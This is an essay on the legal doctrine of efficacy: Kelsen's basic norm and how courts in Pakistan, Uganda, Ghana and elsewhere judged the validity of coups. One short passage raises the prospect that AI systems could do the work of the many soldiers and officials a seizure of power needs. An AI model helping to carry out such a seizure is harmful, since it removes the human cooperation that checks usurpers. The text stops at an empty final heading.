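# The doctrine of efficacy: how courts treat successful revolutions and coups

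## What a court is asked after a seizure of power

Some judges have used the doctrine of efficacy to decide whether a government that took power in a coup can make valid law. The doctrine holds that a new constitutional order becomes binding once people generally obey it, even if its founders took power unlawfully. Pakistan's Supreme Court adopted it in 1958, drawing on the work of the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, and courts across the former British Empire then copied, narrowed or rejected it.

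In a typical case, soldiers arrest the president, suspend the constitution and announce that they will govern by decree. They leave the courts open and most of the ordinary law in place. A few weeks later the police detain an opponent of the regime under a new decree, and the detainee's lawyer applies for habeas corpus, the procedure by which a judge makes a jailer justify holding someone. The lawyer argues that the detention violates the constitutional right to liberty. The government's lawyer replies that the constitution no longer exists and that the decree is now the highest law in the country. To rule on the detention, the judge must decide which lawyer is right, and the judge holds office under the constitution that the soldiers have suspended.

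In the reported cases, the question of whether a coup was valid mostly came up indirectly, through people with ordinary grievances. *Jurisprudence of Successful Treason* (Mahmud, 1994) surveyed every known judgment on the question in post-colonial common-law countries (those that inherited the English system of judge-made precedent), thirteen cases from eleven territories. A county chief in Uganda challenged a detention order. A taxpayer in Seychelles disputed an assessment under an income tax decree issued by the new president. In Ghana, a manager at a state trading company contested his dismissal, and in Cyprus, police constables wanted back the jobs they had lost under a regime that lasted eight days. Nineteen people facing murder charges in Grenada argued that the court due to try them did not lawfully exist. A few litigants challenged the regime directly. In Transkei, a deposed prime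 minister asked the judges to have parliament recalled.

The courts also ruled at different stages. Pakistan's judges ruled twenty days after the president abrogated the constitution, the Seychelles judges about four years after the coup, and Ghana's judges after the soldiers had handed power back to civilians. Judges who rule against a sitting regime risk retaliation, and even after the regime has fallen, a ruling against it could upset years of taxes, appointments and elections based on the disputed decrees.

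### Control, law and the right to rule

A coup is a sudden, unlawful seizure of state power by a small group, usually soldiers or officials. Mahmud cites a count of 232 coups between 1945 and 1978, all but eleven in post-colonial societies. Lawyers use "revolution" more widely, for any change of constitution made in a way that the existing constitution does not allow. Peftinas (2025), in *Unconstitutional Legality*, a study of how courts come to treat unconstitutional acts as lawful, takes this usage from Kelsen, for whom neither the violence nor the number of people involved matters. On this definition, a crowd that storms a palace makes a revolution, and so does a prime minister who suspends the constitution with the army's support, as Milton Obote did in Uganda in 1966. Mahmud objects that the definition groups together very different events. A social revolution rebuilds institutions,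 whereas a coup usually captures the top offices and leaves the courts and most statutes in place, so a judge who treats the two alike may declare that a legal order has ended when most of it survives. A usurper is anyone who exercises state power without lawful title after either kind of event.

Validity is the property of being binding law within a legal system. A judge normally tests a rule's validity by checking whether a higher law authorises it. A regulation is valid if a statute authorises it, and the statute is valid if the constitution authorises it. After a coup, the dispute is about the constitution itself, and there is no higher law to test it against. Efficacy is the fact that people by and large obey a legal order and officials enforce it. Legitimacy is the moral or political right to rule.

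So the judge with the detainee's petition might be asking whether the soldiers actually govern the country, whether their decrees are law, or whether they have any right to govern. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Someone could think that the Seychelles tax decree bound taxpayers and also that the man who issued it had no right to be president. In 1979, rebels in Grenada overthrew a prime minister who was repressive but held office lawfully, and a trial judge later found that most of the population had welcomed them. That welcome may bear heavily on their right to rule, but it leaves open whether the statutes they issued were law.

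Judges have seldom kept these questions separate. The president of the Seychelles Court of Appeal reasoned that a new regime, once firmly in control, becomes "a lawful or legitimate government", inferring both legality and the right to rule from control. Mahmud found that judges used "valid" and "legitimate" interchangeably in nearly all of the judgments. Kelsen's vocabulary is partly to blame. He used "principle of legitimacy" for the rule that laws stay in force until someone changes them in the way the legal order provides, which concerns only validity. The confusion does practical harm because judges who mix the questions treat thin evidence that people are obeying as proof that the rulers deserve obedience. In these cases, the evidence of control often came from affidavits by officials who served the regime, or from facts that the judges declared too well known to need proof.

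Some judges have held that a regime makes valid law only if the population supports it, and they meant to tie legality to something close to legitimacy. Peftinas describes their position in those terms. The position is respectable, but it needs an argument, and using "legality" and "legitimacy" interchangeably does not provide one.

### Five answers

Judges and commentators have offered five main answers to the question of which constitution governs.

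- The new order is law because it works: people by and large obey it, so its decrees bind the court and the detainee stays in prison if a decree permits the detention.
- The new order is law if the people accept it, and on the stricter versions of this test obedience out of fear does not count.
- The regime is unlawful, but some of its acts stand from necessity, because the state or its legal order would collapse without them.
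- The old constitution still binds, the decree is void, and the jailer must release the detainee.
- The court has no power to say, because whether a coup has created a new legal order is not a question that judges can settle.

Rulings based on efficacy, necessity or popular acceptance can all leave the detainee in prison, and Mahmud groups them together as ways of validating a usurpation. They differ in how much power they give the usurper. A court that applies the doctrine of efficacy recognizes the usurper's full power to make law. In 1958, Pakistan's judges accepted that nothing, including fundamental rights, still restricted the new regime's law-making. Necessity is supposed to be much narrower. The court asks whether the emergency required the particular act, and expects the old constitution to return. Judges have not always kept to those limits, and in Pakistan in 1977 a ruling based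 on necessity let a general amend the constitution. Popular acceptance gives the usurper as much power as efficacy does, but is harder to establish, at least where judges insist on real evidence of support.

Mahmud recommends the last answer, which is to decline to rule. Mahmud argues that judges have no agreed standard for deciding when a coup has succeeded and no reliable way to find the facts, and that a ruling either way draws the court into a conflict it cannot win. By declining, the judges withhold their approval from the usurper and preserve the court for its ordinary work. Mahmud also argues that legitimacy is for a society to settle through politics, and that the validity of a whole legal order is a problem for legal theorists, since a court can test a rule only against some higher rule.

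Peftinas thinks Mahmud's proposal cannot work, because a court that goes on enforcing a regime's laws has already treated the constitution behind them as valid, even if it never says so. The detainee's case supports this. If the judge dismisses the petition as a political matter, the decree prevails, and if the judge orders release under the old bill of rights, the old constitution does. Peftinas seems right on the logic. Mahmud's proposal still matters politically, because a usurper who gets obedience from the courts without a judgment that the regime is lawful has got less than he wanted. Mahmud also lists resignation among the court's options, but that is a decision about the judge's own career and conscience, and it leaves the detainee without a ruling.

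In Mahmud's survey, courts upheld every regime that was still in power when they ruled, except one. The exception was Nigeria in 1970, where the military government annulled the judgment by decree fifteen days later. Courts in Pakistan and Cyprus condemned usurpers, but only after those usurpers had fallen. We would expect this record if success creates law, but also if judges were afraid or sympathised with the new rulers, so we cannot tell from the outcomes alone which of the five answers is correct.

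### Why a ruling travelled

New constitutions rarely include rules for judges to follow after the constitution is overthrown, and a judge in a newly independent state had few local decisions to consult. Judges therefore looked to other common-law countries, whose decisions are persuasive but not binding. Kirkby's *Inventing Necessity* follows the problem from a constitutional coup in Pakistan in 1954 to Cyprus, Rhodesia, Uganda, Ghana and Nigeria by 1971. Uganda's High Court found the Pakistani reasoning of 1958 "irresistible and unassailable", and judges in Rhodesia then cited decisions from both countries. A Lesotho court later reviewed the whole line of cases, and its own ruling became the model for Transkei.

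Countries took judges from abroad as well as judgments. *The Portable Coup* (2021), a study by the historian Samuel Fury Childs Daly, describes how Uganda, Tanzania and Botswana staffed their courts from the mid-1960s with judges from the Caribbean and West Africa, especially Nigeria, while coups were spreading across Africa.

Usurpers or their lawyers also read the cases. In 1970 Nigeria's soldiers overrode their Supreme Court with a decree that described their takeover as an "abrupt political change" outside the contemplation of the constitution, which was almost exactly the test Uganda's judges had laid down four years earlier. In Transkei the judges noticed that the local decree resembled Lesotho's so closely that its drafters had probably copied it. A favourable precedent therefore helped later judges write their opinions and also let later officers learn what a court would look for.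 Some judges resisted relying on foreign precedents. The president of Grenada's Court of Appeal warned that a result acceptable in Pakistan or Uganda might be unacceptable in the Caribbean.

### What a judgment is worth to a usurper

Regimes that have seized power still seem to value a judge's opinion. Those in Rhodesia and in Pakistan in 1977 both issued orders that barred the courts from examining their validity, but tolerated it when the courts did so anyway. Mahmud explains this by the public's respect for judges. "Law" and "legality" are words of praise, and a regime with no other claim to office can gain some standing from a court that belonged to the old order.

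A judgment in a new regime's favour helps it with several audiences, including civil servants, who need to know whose orders to follow. When Rhodesia's white minority government declared independence from Britain in 1965, the British governor told public servants not to assist the rebellion but to carry on with their normal tasks. Those instructions were hard to reconcile for officials such as tax collectors, whose normal work supported the rebel government. A judgment in the regime's favour ends that difficulty. One of the Rhodesian appeal judges remarked that only uncertainty about the High Court's attitude had cast doubt on the government's status.

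Soldiers have more at stake, because an unsuccessful coup is treason. After a failed attempt in Bophuthatswana in 1988, prosecutors charged its leader and 194 others with that crime. Transkei's new rulers, who had succeeded a few weeks earlier, included in their decree a clause protecting members of the armed forces from lawsuits and prosecution over the takeover. But such a clause is valid only if the regime has the power to make law, which a court has to confirm.

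Lenders also benefit when the country's own judges uphold a regime, because the ruling weakens a later government's argument that the regime had no legal power to bind the state and that its debts need not be repaid. Foreign governments have their own tests for deciding whom to recognise, but one that already wants to deal with the new rulers can cite the judgment as a reason. Foreign recognition can also influence a court, as it did in Uganda, where the court counted it in the regime's favour.

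The effect of a court's judgment is hard to measure. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported a speech at a jurists' conference in the 1970s in which the speaker said that the 1958 ruling had "fully helped the dictator to entrench himself in power". But he was welcoming Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, an elected leader who had good reason to like that criticism, and the army might well have kept power without the court. Usurpers can also remove uncooperative judges. In 1977 Pakistan's military government removed the chief justice within two days of the Supreme Court agreeing to hear a challenge to the coup. Mahmud thinks judges may be able to win some concessions because the regime wants their approval, but not many, because the soldiers decide whether to enforce the court's orders. The court's approval is most useful to the regime in dealing with people whose help it needs but cannot compel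 one by one.

AI systems could do work that once required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. Would a court that looks for obedience, or even for acceptance, then have to ratify a seizure of power that hardly anyone had agreed to help carry out?

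## Kelsen's basic norm and the principle of efficacy

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist, wanted to describe law without judging it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law*, he complained that the legal philosophies of the early twentieth century, when he began his career, either mixed law with politics and morals or reduced it to natural or social science. He called his own theory "pure" because it dealt with law alone. His account of revolutions appears in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945) and, with small changes, in the second edition of *Pure Theory of Law* (English translation 1967).

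Kelsen's theory starts from ordinary commands. A bandit and a tax official may each order someone to hand over money, and both may be able to enforce the order. For Kelsen, only the official's order is valid, because another rule authorises the official to give it. A valid order is one that the person who receives it ought to obey.

### From a parking fine to the basic norm

Suppose a traffic warden fines a driver for parking in a forbidden place. Why ought the driver to pay?

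- The fine binds the driver because a town by-law forbids parking there and empowers wardens to issue fines.
- The by-law is valid because a statute lets town councils regulate parking.
- The statute is valid because parliament passed it in the way the constitution prescribes.
- The constitution may be valid because an earlier parliament adopted it under the amendment rules of an older constitution.
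- Sooner or later we reach a constitution that nobody made under an earlier one. Kelsen called it the historically first constitution.

Kelsen asked what makes a hanging an execution and not a murder, and the answer follows the same chain of legal authority back to the first constitution. The people who laid down that constitution had no legal authority to do so. They either broke an earlier constitution or founded a legal order where none had existed, and Kelsen remarked that the founder might be "an individual usurper". A court that condemns usurpers may therefore derive its own powers from a constitution that a usurper made.

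No enacted rule makes the first constitution binding. Kelsen argued that lawyers assume it is binding, and he called this assumption the basic norm (*Grundnorm*). His short version of it was "One ought to behave as the constitution prescribes." In the longer version, officials ought to use coercion only under the conditions and in the manner that the first constitution and the rules made under it prescribe.

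Kelsen held that the chain of authority cannot end in a plain fact, such as the founders signing the document or people obeying it, because no fact can by itself establish what anyone ought to do. "God issued the Ten Commandments" creates a duty only for someone who accepts that one ought to obey God, and "the council passed this by-law" creates a duty for drivers only if people ought to obey the council's by-laws. So each link needs both a fact and a higher "ought". The first constitution has the fact, since certain people adopted it, but there is no enacted "ought" above it. Nobody could have enacted one, because doing so would have required authority from a still higher rule. The chain must therefore go on forever, end in a fact that creates no duty, or end in an "ought" that we assume, and Kelsen chose the last. A believer could add that God empowered the founders, but this only replaces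 one assumed "ought" with another, and Kelsen's theory did without it.

The assumption of a basic norm commits a lawyer to very little. Kelsen thought that jurists make it, mostly without noticing, whenever they speak of legal duties and rights. Peftinas stresses that it implies no approval of the legal order and that nobody is obliged to make it. Someone who refuses can describe wardens, judges and prisons as organised force, without mentioning duty. The assumption also doesn't restrict what the law may contain. Kelsen accepted that "any kind of content might be law", so injustice does not make a usurper's decree invalid.

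### Efficacy as a condition

A chain of validity does not show whether a legal order is in force. The law of a vanished kingdom has such a chain, and so does a constitution that an exile drafts for a country that ignores it. Kelsen therefore added the principle of efficacy, under which a rule is valid only if it belongs to a legal order that is by and large effective, meaning obeyed and enforced. Once the order as a whole stops being effective, all its rules cease to be valid, including those that nobody repealed.

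Efficacy, in Kelsen's words, is "a condition, not the reason of validity". *Pure Theory of Law* puts the argument as a syllogism, which runs roughly as follows:

- One ought to obey a constitution that people have actually established and that is effective.
- This constitution is established and effective.
- So one ought to obey it, and the legal order based on it is valid.

Obedience to a constitution is a fact, and the "ought" comes entirely from the assumed basic norm. Obedience creates no duty unless the basic norm is assumed, and the basic norm applies only to a constitution that is in fact obeyed. Kelsen compared this to staying alive, which requires having been born and eating but is not the same as either.

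Some critics of the courts rely on this distinction to argue that judges who treated effective control as enough mistook a condition for a sufficient ground. Raza (2017), in *On the Disruption of Post-colonial Constitutional Order*, similarly concludes that the main steps of Kelsen's theory do not support efficacy as the basis of a coup's legality. Peftinas replies that the theory contains no further condition for a new order. According to Kelsen, jurists presuppose the new basic norm as soon as the old constitution has lost its effectiveness and the new one has gained it, and they cannot choose the norm's content arbitrarily. Peftinas seems to have the stronger argument. Under the distinction, no one can deduce a duty from obedience alone, but this does not help a displaced government, because the basic norm always attaches to whichever constitution is effective.

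The condition applies differently to a single rule. A driver who tears up a parking ticket and leaves the country does not make the by-law invalid, since the fine exists to deal with disobedience. Kelsen said the same of a thief who escapes the judge. A new statute also binds from the day it takes effect, before anyone has had to obey it. But a rule that nobody obeys or applies over a long period lapses through "desuetude". Kelsen treated desuetude as a custom that works like a repealing statute, and he denied that legislation could rule it out. A by-law can therefore lose its validity while the legal order remains valid, but if the order collapses, even a well-obeyed by-law loses its basis.

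Kelsen also set an upper limit on efficacy. A rule that people could not break would be pointless, because it would amount to "You ought to do what you actually do." Every legal order therefore tolerates some disobedience.

### When a revolution succeeds or fails

A law normally lasts until someone repeals it in the way the legal order provides. The exception is a revolution, which for Kelsen means any change or replacement of the constitution that the constitution does not provide for.

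In *General Theory of Law and State*, Kelsen gives the example of a group that tries to overthrow a monarchy by force and set up a republic. If people come to behave, by and large, as the republic's rules require, jurists begin to assume that one ought to obey the republican constitution, and the group counts as a lawful government. If people do not, the monarchy's constitution still governs, and the group has committed treason under it. The legal character of the seizure therefore depends on what happens afterwards.

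Critics including Julius Stone and Joseph Raz have argued that Kelsen's reasoning is circular. Jurists need the basic norm to tell which commands are law, but they must see which commands work as law before they know which basic norm to assume. Kelsen's defenders answer that he was explaining how lawyers understand legal orders that already operate. An observer can see whose commands people obey and officials enforce without first calling those commands law. This answer probably saves the theory, but it makes the theory backward-looking, so it offers little help to a judge who must rule in the first month after a coup or revolution.

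The parking by-law got its validity from the old constitution, which is gone. If wardens still issue fines under it, Kelsen says, this is only because the new constitution has expressly or tacitly adopted it, much as Germany once adopted Roman law. The wording and the fine are the same, but legally it is a new by-law with a new reason for its validity. Kelsen concluded that a revolution always replaces the whole legal order, however few laws the revolutionaries rewrite. In 1958, Pakistan's military government issued an order keeping most existing laws in force. Peftinas reads this as agreeing with the theory, although an official who didn't know Kelsen's work might have drafted the same order out of caution.

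### How much obedience

Kelsen never put a figure on "by and large". He said that the match between law and behaviour must not fall below a certain minimum.

Peftinas shows why efficacy would be hard to quantify. Acts of compliance cannot be counted, since people exercise free speech whenever they publish an opinion and nobody keeps a tally. Breaches also differ in seriousness, and a government can survive widespread copyright infringement more easily than an army that ignores the cabinet. Assessing efficacy also requires predicting whether a government can restore control within a foreseeable time, since one that has lost the capital for a weekend may win it back.

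When a new regime adopts the old laws, everyday obedience does not show which constitution is effective. A driver who pays a parking fine a week after the coup is obeying a rule that belongs to both the old and new orders, as are people who pay their usual taxes or perform their contracts. The useful evidence comes from points on which the two constitutions conflict: whose orders the army follows, whose enactments the police enforce, and which officials the treasury pays. Most of these are acts of officials, which fits Kelsen's view of law as rules about when officials should apply force. Peftinas notes that Kelsen measured efficacy mainly by whether officials apply those rules. On this view, an order can be effective even if most of the population resents it.

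Kelsen came closest to a usable test when he asked why the rules of a robber gang are not law. He answered that they lack "lasting effectiveness", and that they would become law if the gang controlled a territory so completely that no other coercive order could be valid there. A new regime would therefore need to last and to have no working rival. Peftinas concludes that nothing in Kelsen supports treating a coup as successful as soon as its leaders announce that the constitution is gone. The main complaint against Pakistan's judges in 1958 is that they did this.

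### The gap between two orders

The old constitution may stop being effective before any new one takes hold. On Kelsen's premises, there is then no valid constitution and therefore no law. Courts would have no jurisdiction, and a jailer's detention of a prisoner would be neither lawful nor unlawful. Peftinas finds this hard to reconcile with experience, because even when a country is close to civil war, local offices often stay open, courts may sit, and people continue to honor their contracts.

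Kelsen could reply that jurists keep the old basic norm until a successor is ready. He usually described the old order's loss of effectiveness and the new order's gain as a single event, and when a revolution fails, the old constitution has plainly been valid throughout. But this does not cover an old order that has collapsed without a successor, because Kelsen also insisted that an order loses its validity when it loses its effectiveness. A better reply relies on the vagueness of his requirement that an order be effective "by and large". If an order can remain valid despite a lot of disobedience, true gaps should be rare and short. A new constitution can also retroactively validate what officials did in the meantime, but that comes too late for a prisoner whose petition reaches a judge during the gap.

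### Small breaches

Under Kelsen's definition, even a small unconstitutional change can be a revolution. If a parliament extended its own term by six months without the referendum that the constitution requires, and everyone accepted this, it would be a revolution, and the whole legal order would have ended and started again. Peftinas goes further, arguing that if officials accept any unlawful act as valid, even a defective contract, and no higher rule explains why, the chain of validity breaks just as it did in the French Revolution.

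One reply is to accept the result and use "revolution" to mean only a change in why rules are valid. Daily life need not change, since the new order tacitly adopts the old rules. This is consistent, but the word then no longer refers specifically to the events that trouble courts.

Kelsen had another reply, which commentators call the doctrine of normative alternatives. Legal orders often provide for their own breach. A defective administrative order, for example, may count as valid until a court annuls it, so the law in effect authorises either a correct order or a defective one that no court has annulled. If constitutions work in the same way, parliament's extra six months are valid until a court rules otherwise, and the legal order is unbroken. Peftinas points out that a sufficiently generous reading would treat a successful coup as one more defective act that no court had annulled, leaving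 no revolutions to explain. Kelsen needs to limit the doctrine, but it is hard to see how he could do so without asking how serious the breach was, which his definition leaves out.

A third possibility is to give up the idea that every rule in a legal system derives its validity from a single chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics, including Raz, have shown legal systems to be much less neatly unified than Kelsen assumed, though it still treats the basic norm as crucial to his explanation of why law claims to bind. If legal systems are more loosely structured, a break in the constitution need not invalidate ordinary rules such as a parking by-law. H.L.A. Hart, John Finnis and J.W. Harris each offered an account of continuity that competes with Kelsen's.

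### International law as the higher order

So far the national constitution has been the highest enacted law, but Kelsen also described the system with international law above it. He argued that under a customary rule of international law, a government in exclusive and effective control of a territory's population is its legitimate government, however it came to power. The chain of laws behind the parking fine then gains one more link, because the first constitution is valid under a rule of international law that authorises whoever establishes an effective order. Kelsen concluded that efficacy, which had appeared only in the jurist's assumption, becomes a condition set by positive law, meaning law that people have made. A successful revolution becomes a way of making law that international law allows.

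Kelsen identified the state with its legal order. On the national version of his theory, a revolution that replaces the order therefore seems to replace the state too, leaving no state responsible for the old one's treaties and debts. International law avoids this problem by treating the state as the same one throughout. Pakistan's Supreme Court relied on this argument in 1958, reasoning in a passage Mahmud quotes that a revolution brings about "no change in the corpus or international entity of the State".

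But the chain still ends in an assumption, because someone can ask why states ought to obey international law. In *Hans Kelsen, international law and the 'primitive' legal order*, Edwards (2025) traces Kelsen's assumption, in work from 1920 to 1960, that legal thinking itself makes international law a unified system resting on a presupposed basic norm. Anyone who doubts this unity has reason to doubt the argument built on it. Custom can also change. Peftinas observes that the theory would allow a customary rule that revolutionary governments are lawful only if they are democratic, and a junta in full control would then fail Kelsen's own test.

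The two versions also have different consequences for old statutes. If the national constitution is at the top of the chain, all the old law falls with it. If international law is at the top, some or all of it might continue, depending on what international law provides. Peftinas criticises the Pakistani court for combining the two, taking the destruction of the old order from the national version and the legality of the new government from the international one. The international version has nonetheless lasted. Kumar (2016) notes in *International Law, Kelsen and the Aberrant Revolution* that courts and scholars have repeatedly described Kelsen's account of revolution as a doctrine of international law.

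Kelsen compared the two versions to frames of reference in physics, which are equally correct, and said that the choice between them depends on considerations outside legal theory, such as political ones. Peftinas considers this the greatest flaw in looking to Kelsen for guidance, because a Kelsenian can redescribe almost any ruling on a coup to fit the theory. Kelsen might well have agreed that judges should look elsewhere, since he wrote that the propositions of his theory were not legal rules and did not bind judges. Judges in Pakistan and Uganda nevertheless turned the principle of efficacy into a rule for deciding cases.

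## Efficacy as a rule for judges: Dosso, Matovu and Asma Jilani

The doctrine of efficacy entered the common law through an appeal about murder convictions. According to The Lex's blog post *The State Vs Dosso & another*, Dosso and Muhammad Khan, from Loralai in Balochistan, were serving prison terms under the Frontier Crimes Regulation of 1901. This colonial law for the tribal areas let a deputy commissioner refer a criminal case to a council of elders instead of a court. The High Court held that the regulation breached the guarantee of equality in Pakistan's 1956 constitution and set the convictions aside. The state then appealed to the Supreme Court.

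On 7 October 1958, before the judges heard the appeal, President Iskander Mirza abrogated the constitution under which he held office, dissolved the assemblies and declared martial law, with the army's commander, General Ayub Khan, in charge. Mahmud thinks Mirza acted to avoid a general election due the next February. On 10 October Mirza issued the Laws (Continuance in Force) Order. It kept the courts open and provided that the country would be governed "as nearly as may be" in accordance with the old constitution, subject to whatever the president or the martial law administrator decreed. Pending applications for writs (court orders against officials) would lapse unless the Order provided for them.

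Chief Justice Hamoodur Rahman recounted in the *Asma Jilani Case* (1972), in which the Supreme Court of Pakistan overruled Dosso, that the court had heard the Dosso appeals on 13 October and announced the next day that the writs had lapsed. Accounts differ over whether it gave its reasons on 23 or 27 October, but they agree that Mirza lost office within about a day of its doing so.

### What Munir decided

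The issue in the appeal was how the Order affected the pending writs. Muhammad Munir, the chief justice in 1958, first asked whether the Order was law, and he used Kelsen's theory to answer. He adopted Kelsen's definition of a revolution and held that the leaders' motives made no difference. Leaders who failed were traitors, but if they could get the inhabitants to conform, the revolution became "a law-creating fact", and judges should measure its legality "by reference to its own success". He found that this revolution had succeeded and therefore met the test.

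The prisoners' lawyers argued that the Order itself preserved fundamental rights, since it kept the abrogated constitution as a guide to government. Munir disagreed. Under the new legal order, he wrote, "there is no such thing as a fundamental right" unless the new rulers chose to enact one. Without the guarantee of equality, there was nothing legally wrong with the Frontier Crimes Regulation, and the convictions stood.

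Even if the Order was valid, Munir read it harshly, giving the new rulers more power than they had claimed in it. Mirza had kept habeas corpus and certiorari (an order quashing an official decision), the writs the prisoners had obtained. He had barred writs only against the martial law authorities, and the prisoners' writs concerned a deputy commissioner. Rahman pointed this out in 1972, and a majority of the court had already rejected part of Munir's reading in 1961.

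He had also done so without hearing the other side. Yahya Bakhtiar, who represented one of the prisoners in 1958 and was attorney-general by 1972, told the court he had been unable to argue that the Order was invalid. Rahman thought this made the passages on Kelsen little more than remarks in passing, which do not bind later courts. Munir recalled in a 1968 newspaper article that Mirza had summoned him to Karachi and shown him the draft Order, and that he had suggested changes to its provisions on writs. Rahman cited Munir's long judicial experience and declined to call this bias, which seems generous.

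### Uganda's four requirements

Uganda's High Court had more information when it faced the same question. In February 1966 Prime Minister Milton Obote, facing demands in parliament for an inquiry into corruption allegations against him, took full power with the army's support. Kirkby describes how parliament adopted a new constitution that April. Air force jets circled over Kampala, and members found copies of the draft in their pigeonholes. They debated it surrounded by soldiers. The opposition walked out, and the remaining members passed it by 55 votes to 4. Ugandans called it the "pigeonhole constitution".

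In August the government served a detention order on Michael Matovu, a county chief. He applied for habeas corpus, relying on the bill of rights in the 1962 constitution. The government tried to keep the new constitution's validity out of the case, arguing that the judges had sworn allegiance to it and that making a constitution is a political act. The judges rejected both arguments. They had sworn to do right under the constitution "as by law established", so they had to satisfy themselves that the law had established this one.

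They then reduced Munir's reasoning to four requirements:

- There must be an abrupt political change, meaning a coup or a revolution.
- The existing constitution must not have contemplated the change.
- The change must destroy the whole legal order, except for what the new rulers preserve.
- The new constitution and government must be effective.

Most of this list defines a revolution, and any usurper who tears up a constitution will satisfy that part, so the test depends almost entirely on effectiveness. In Matovu, the judges relied on affidavits from many officials, who swore that the new constitution was working and that the people had accepted it. Nobody contradicted them, but a county chief in detention was badly placed to collect evidence about the state of the country, and there had been enough opposition to Obote's takeover that he declared martial law that May.

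The judges added that every foreign country Uganda dealt with had recognised the new government, although they said that recognition of the head of state was not strictly part of their enquiry. They dismissed Matovu's application. His detention rested on regulations made under a 1963 statute, which they treated as valid under the new constitution by applying Kelsen's idea that a new constitution tacitly adopts old laws.

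### The argument, step by step

The reasoning in both cases comes to this:

- A constitution is valid only if it is effective.
- The old constitution has stopped being effective, and the new one is effective.
- So the new constitution is valid and the old one is not.
- A court must apply the valid constitution, so it must apply the new one.

In the first step, effectiveness is a necessary condition of validity, but in the conclusion it is a sufficient one. Justice Yaqub Ali made this objection in 1972, quoting Kelsen's own distinction between a condition of validity and the reason for it.

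Kelsen could answer that jurists presuppose a basic norm for whichever constitution is effective. But a presupposition is something a person makes, and no affidavit can prove it. A historian does no harm by making it to describe Pakistan in 1960 as a country with a legal system, but when a judge makes it in the first weeks after a coup, two men stay in prison as a result.

The courts' more serious misreading of Kelsen was to treat his theory as binding on judges, when he had written that it was not. A. K. Brohi, who assisted the court in 1972 as an independent adviser, said the court in Dosso had confused a theory about law with the law itself. Kirkby makes a similar point about Munir and the judges who followed him, and adds that H.L.A. Hart, the leading English legal philosopher of the period, did not offer his theory as a guide for judges either.

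The objection has limits, though, because common-law judges make rules and are free to take one from a philosopher. But they should give a reason for thinking it a good rule. Munir gave none, because he presented the principle as a settled doctrine on which "the whole science of modern jurisprudence" rested. Had he presented it as a choice, he would have had to explain why a court should make success the test when doing so might encourage other generals to seize power.

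Munir came closest to naming a legal source when he said that international law recognised a successful coup as a way to change a constitution. Rahman replied that recognition by other states concerns who may represent a country abroad, whereas a person becomes head of state through the country's own law. Yaqub Ali gave the example of East Pakistan, which had just broken away as Bangladesh. Its new government was in control and many states had recognised it, yet no court in Pakistan would treat its decrees as law. The example is weaker than it looks, because Pakistan's own legal order was still effective where Yaqub Ali's court sat, so a follower of Kelsen would also expect the court to go on applying it. But it does show that a court needs more than foreign recognition before it accepts a new legal order.

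Whether the new order is effective is a question of fact, but in 1958 Munir cited no evidence, and the court announced the result a week after the coup. Ayub then arrested Mirza and sent him out of the country, and Rahman asked what had become of the efficacy that the court had just recognised. The question is fair, but the episode proves less than Munir's critics suppose, because Ayub went on governing under Mirza's Order. If the test is whether the legal order lasted, Munir guessed right. His theory still could not account for Mirza's removal. Ayub owed his post to Mirza and annulled no constitution when he removed him, so it is unclear whether Munir's test would make the removal a second revolution or a crime.

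Judges are also among the officials whose cooperation makes an order effective, so a court that finds a regime effective makes it more so. Pakistan's chief justice, A. R. Cornelius, described this effect when lawyers asked the court in 1968 to reconsider Dosso, in which he had dissented on some points. He refused. For more than three and a half years, he wrote, officials had acted in a belief "sustained by the view of the Supreme Court" that nobody could use fundamental rights against them, and the ruling had become "a part of Martial Law".

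Ayub's army would probably have stayed in power whatever the judges said, so the timing of a judgment matters more than the fact that it can influence events. In the first week, civil servants and officers may still be deciding whom to follow, and a judgment could sway some of them. After several years it would sway almost nobody, and a judge can report who controls the country much as a witness would. The objection is therefore strong against Dosso and weaker against Matovu, where the court ruled after Obote had governed for months.

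The last step, from validity to the court's duty, raises a problem about the court's own authority. Munir held that after a revolution courts "lose their existing jurisdictions" and keep only what the new constitution gives them. If so, he could never have ruled against the regime, because such a ruling would have denied his own power to make it. Yet in his 1968 article he recalled thinking, just after the coup, that his court "still had the right to say" whether events had been legal. These positions are inconsistent. Either the judges keep some authority from the old order and must explain why they may use it to validate that order's overthrow, or they keep none and their finding that the coup is valid has no authority.

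### A defence of the judges

The usual alternative to efficacy is to require that a constitution have an unbroken legal descent, a test that Pakistan's 1956 constitution would have had difficulty meeting. The Governor-General had dissolved the country's first Constituent Assembly in 1954, unconstitutionally in Rahman's view, and the assembly that replaced it existed because of a court opinion based on necessity. Lawyers in 1972 argued that the 1956 constitution was therefore the work of an illegal assembly. A judge who never accepts that a successful break can become a source of law may find no law left to apply, yet must still decide whether prisoners like those in Dosso stay in jail.

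Efficacy also lets a judge avoid deciding whether a coup was good. Rasool (2019), in *An Analysis of the Supreme Court of Pakistan's Application of Kelsen's Grundnorm*, observes that because Kelsen separated law from morality, his theory can be applied without judging how a new legal system came about, which makes it particularly useful during a change of regime. Usurpers claim patriotic motives, and a court that weighed those claims would soon be choosing politicians according to its own preferences.

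A court can also use recognition to restrain the regime. In the early 1960s Rahman, then a junior member of the Supreme Court, reasoned that if the revolution had made Mirza's Order the fundamental law, the rulers were bound by it too. The court refused to give effect to orders by a regional martial law administrator that conflicted with existing law. Rahman later said he had been trying to put the administrator in the "straight jacket" of his own legal order. The possibility of such restraint is probably the best practical argument for the doctrine, since a regime that wants the standing of a lawful government may accept some of the limits that come with it.

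These points give judges good reason to apply the ordinary law of a regime that has lasted, and to hold it to its own rules, but they do little to justify Munir's decision, which he made a week into a coup, on a question counsel could not argue, and which sacrificed the bill of rights.

### Ghana declines the theory

In Ghana, a civilian government invoked Kelsen in an ordinary employment dispute. After the soldiers who had seized power in 1966 handed it back, the 1969 constitution let the new government end appointments to offices that the military regime had established. Sallah, a manager at a state trading company, lost his job under this provision, although the company was older than the coup. The government argued that the coup had destroyed the old legal order, so every office that survived it owed its existence to the soldiers. In *Sallah* (1970), most of the judges preferred the ordinary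 meaning of "established" and found for the manager. Kelsen was rejected as "remote" and "doctrinaire", words that Mahmud quotes.

The case is weak evidence of how Ghana's judges would have treated a sitting junta, because no usurper's power depended on the answer. But it shows that they could decide what a text meant without first identifying the basic norm that made it valid.

### Pakistan overrules Dosso

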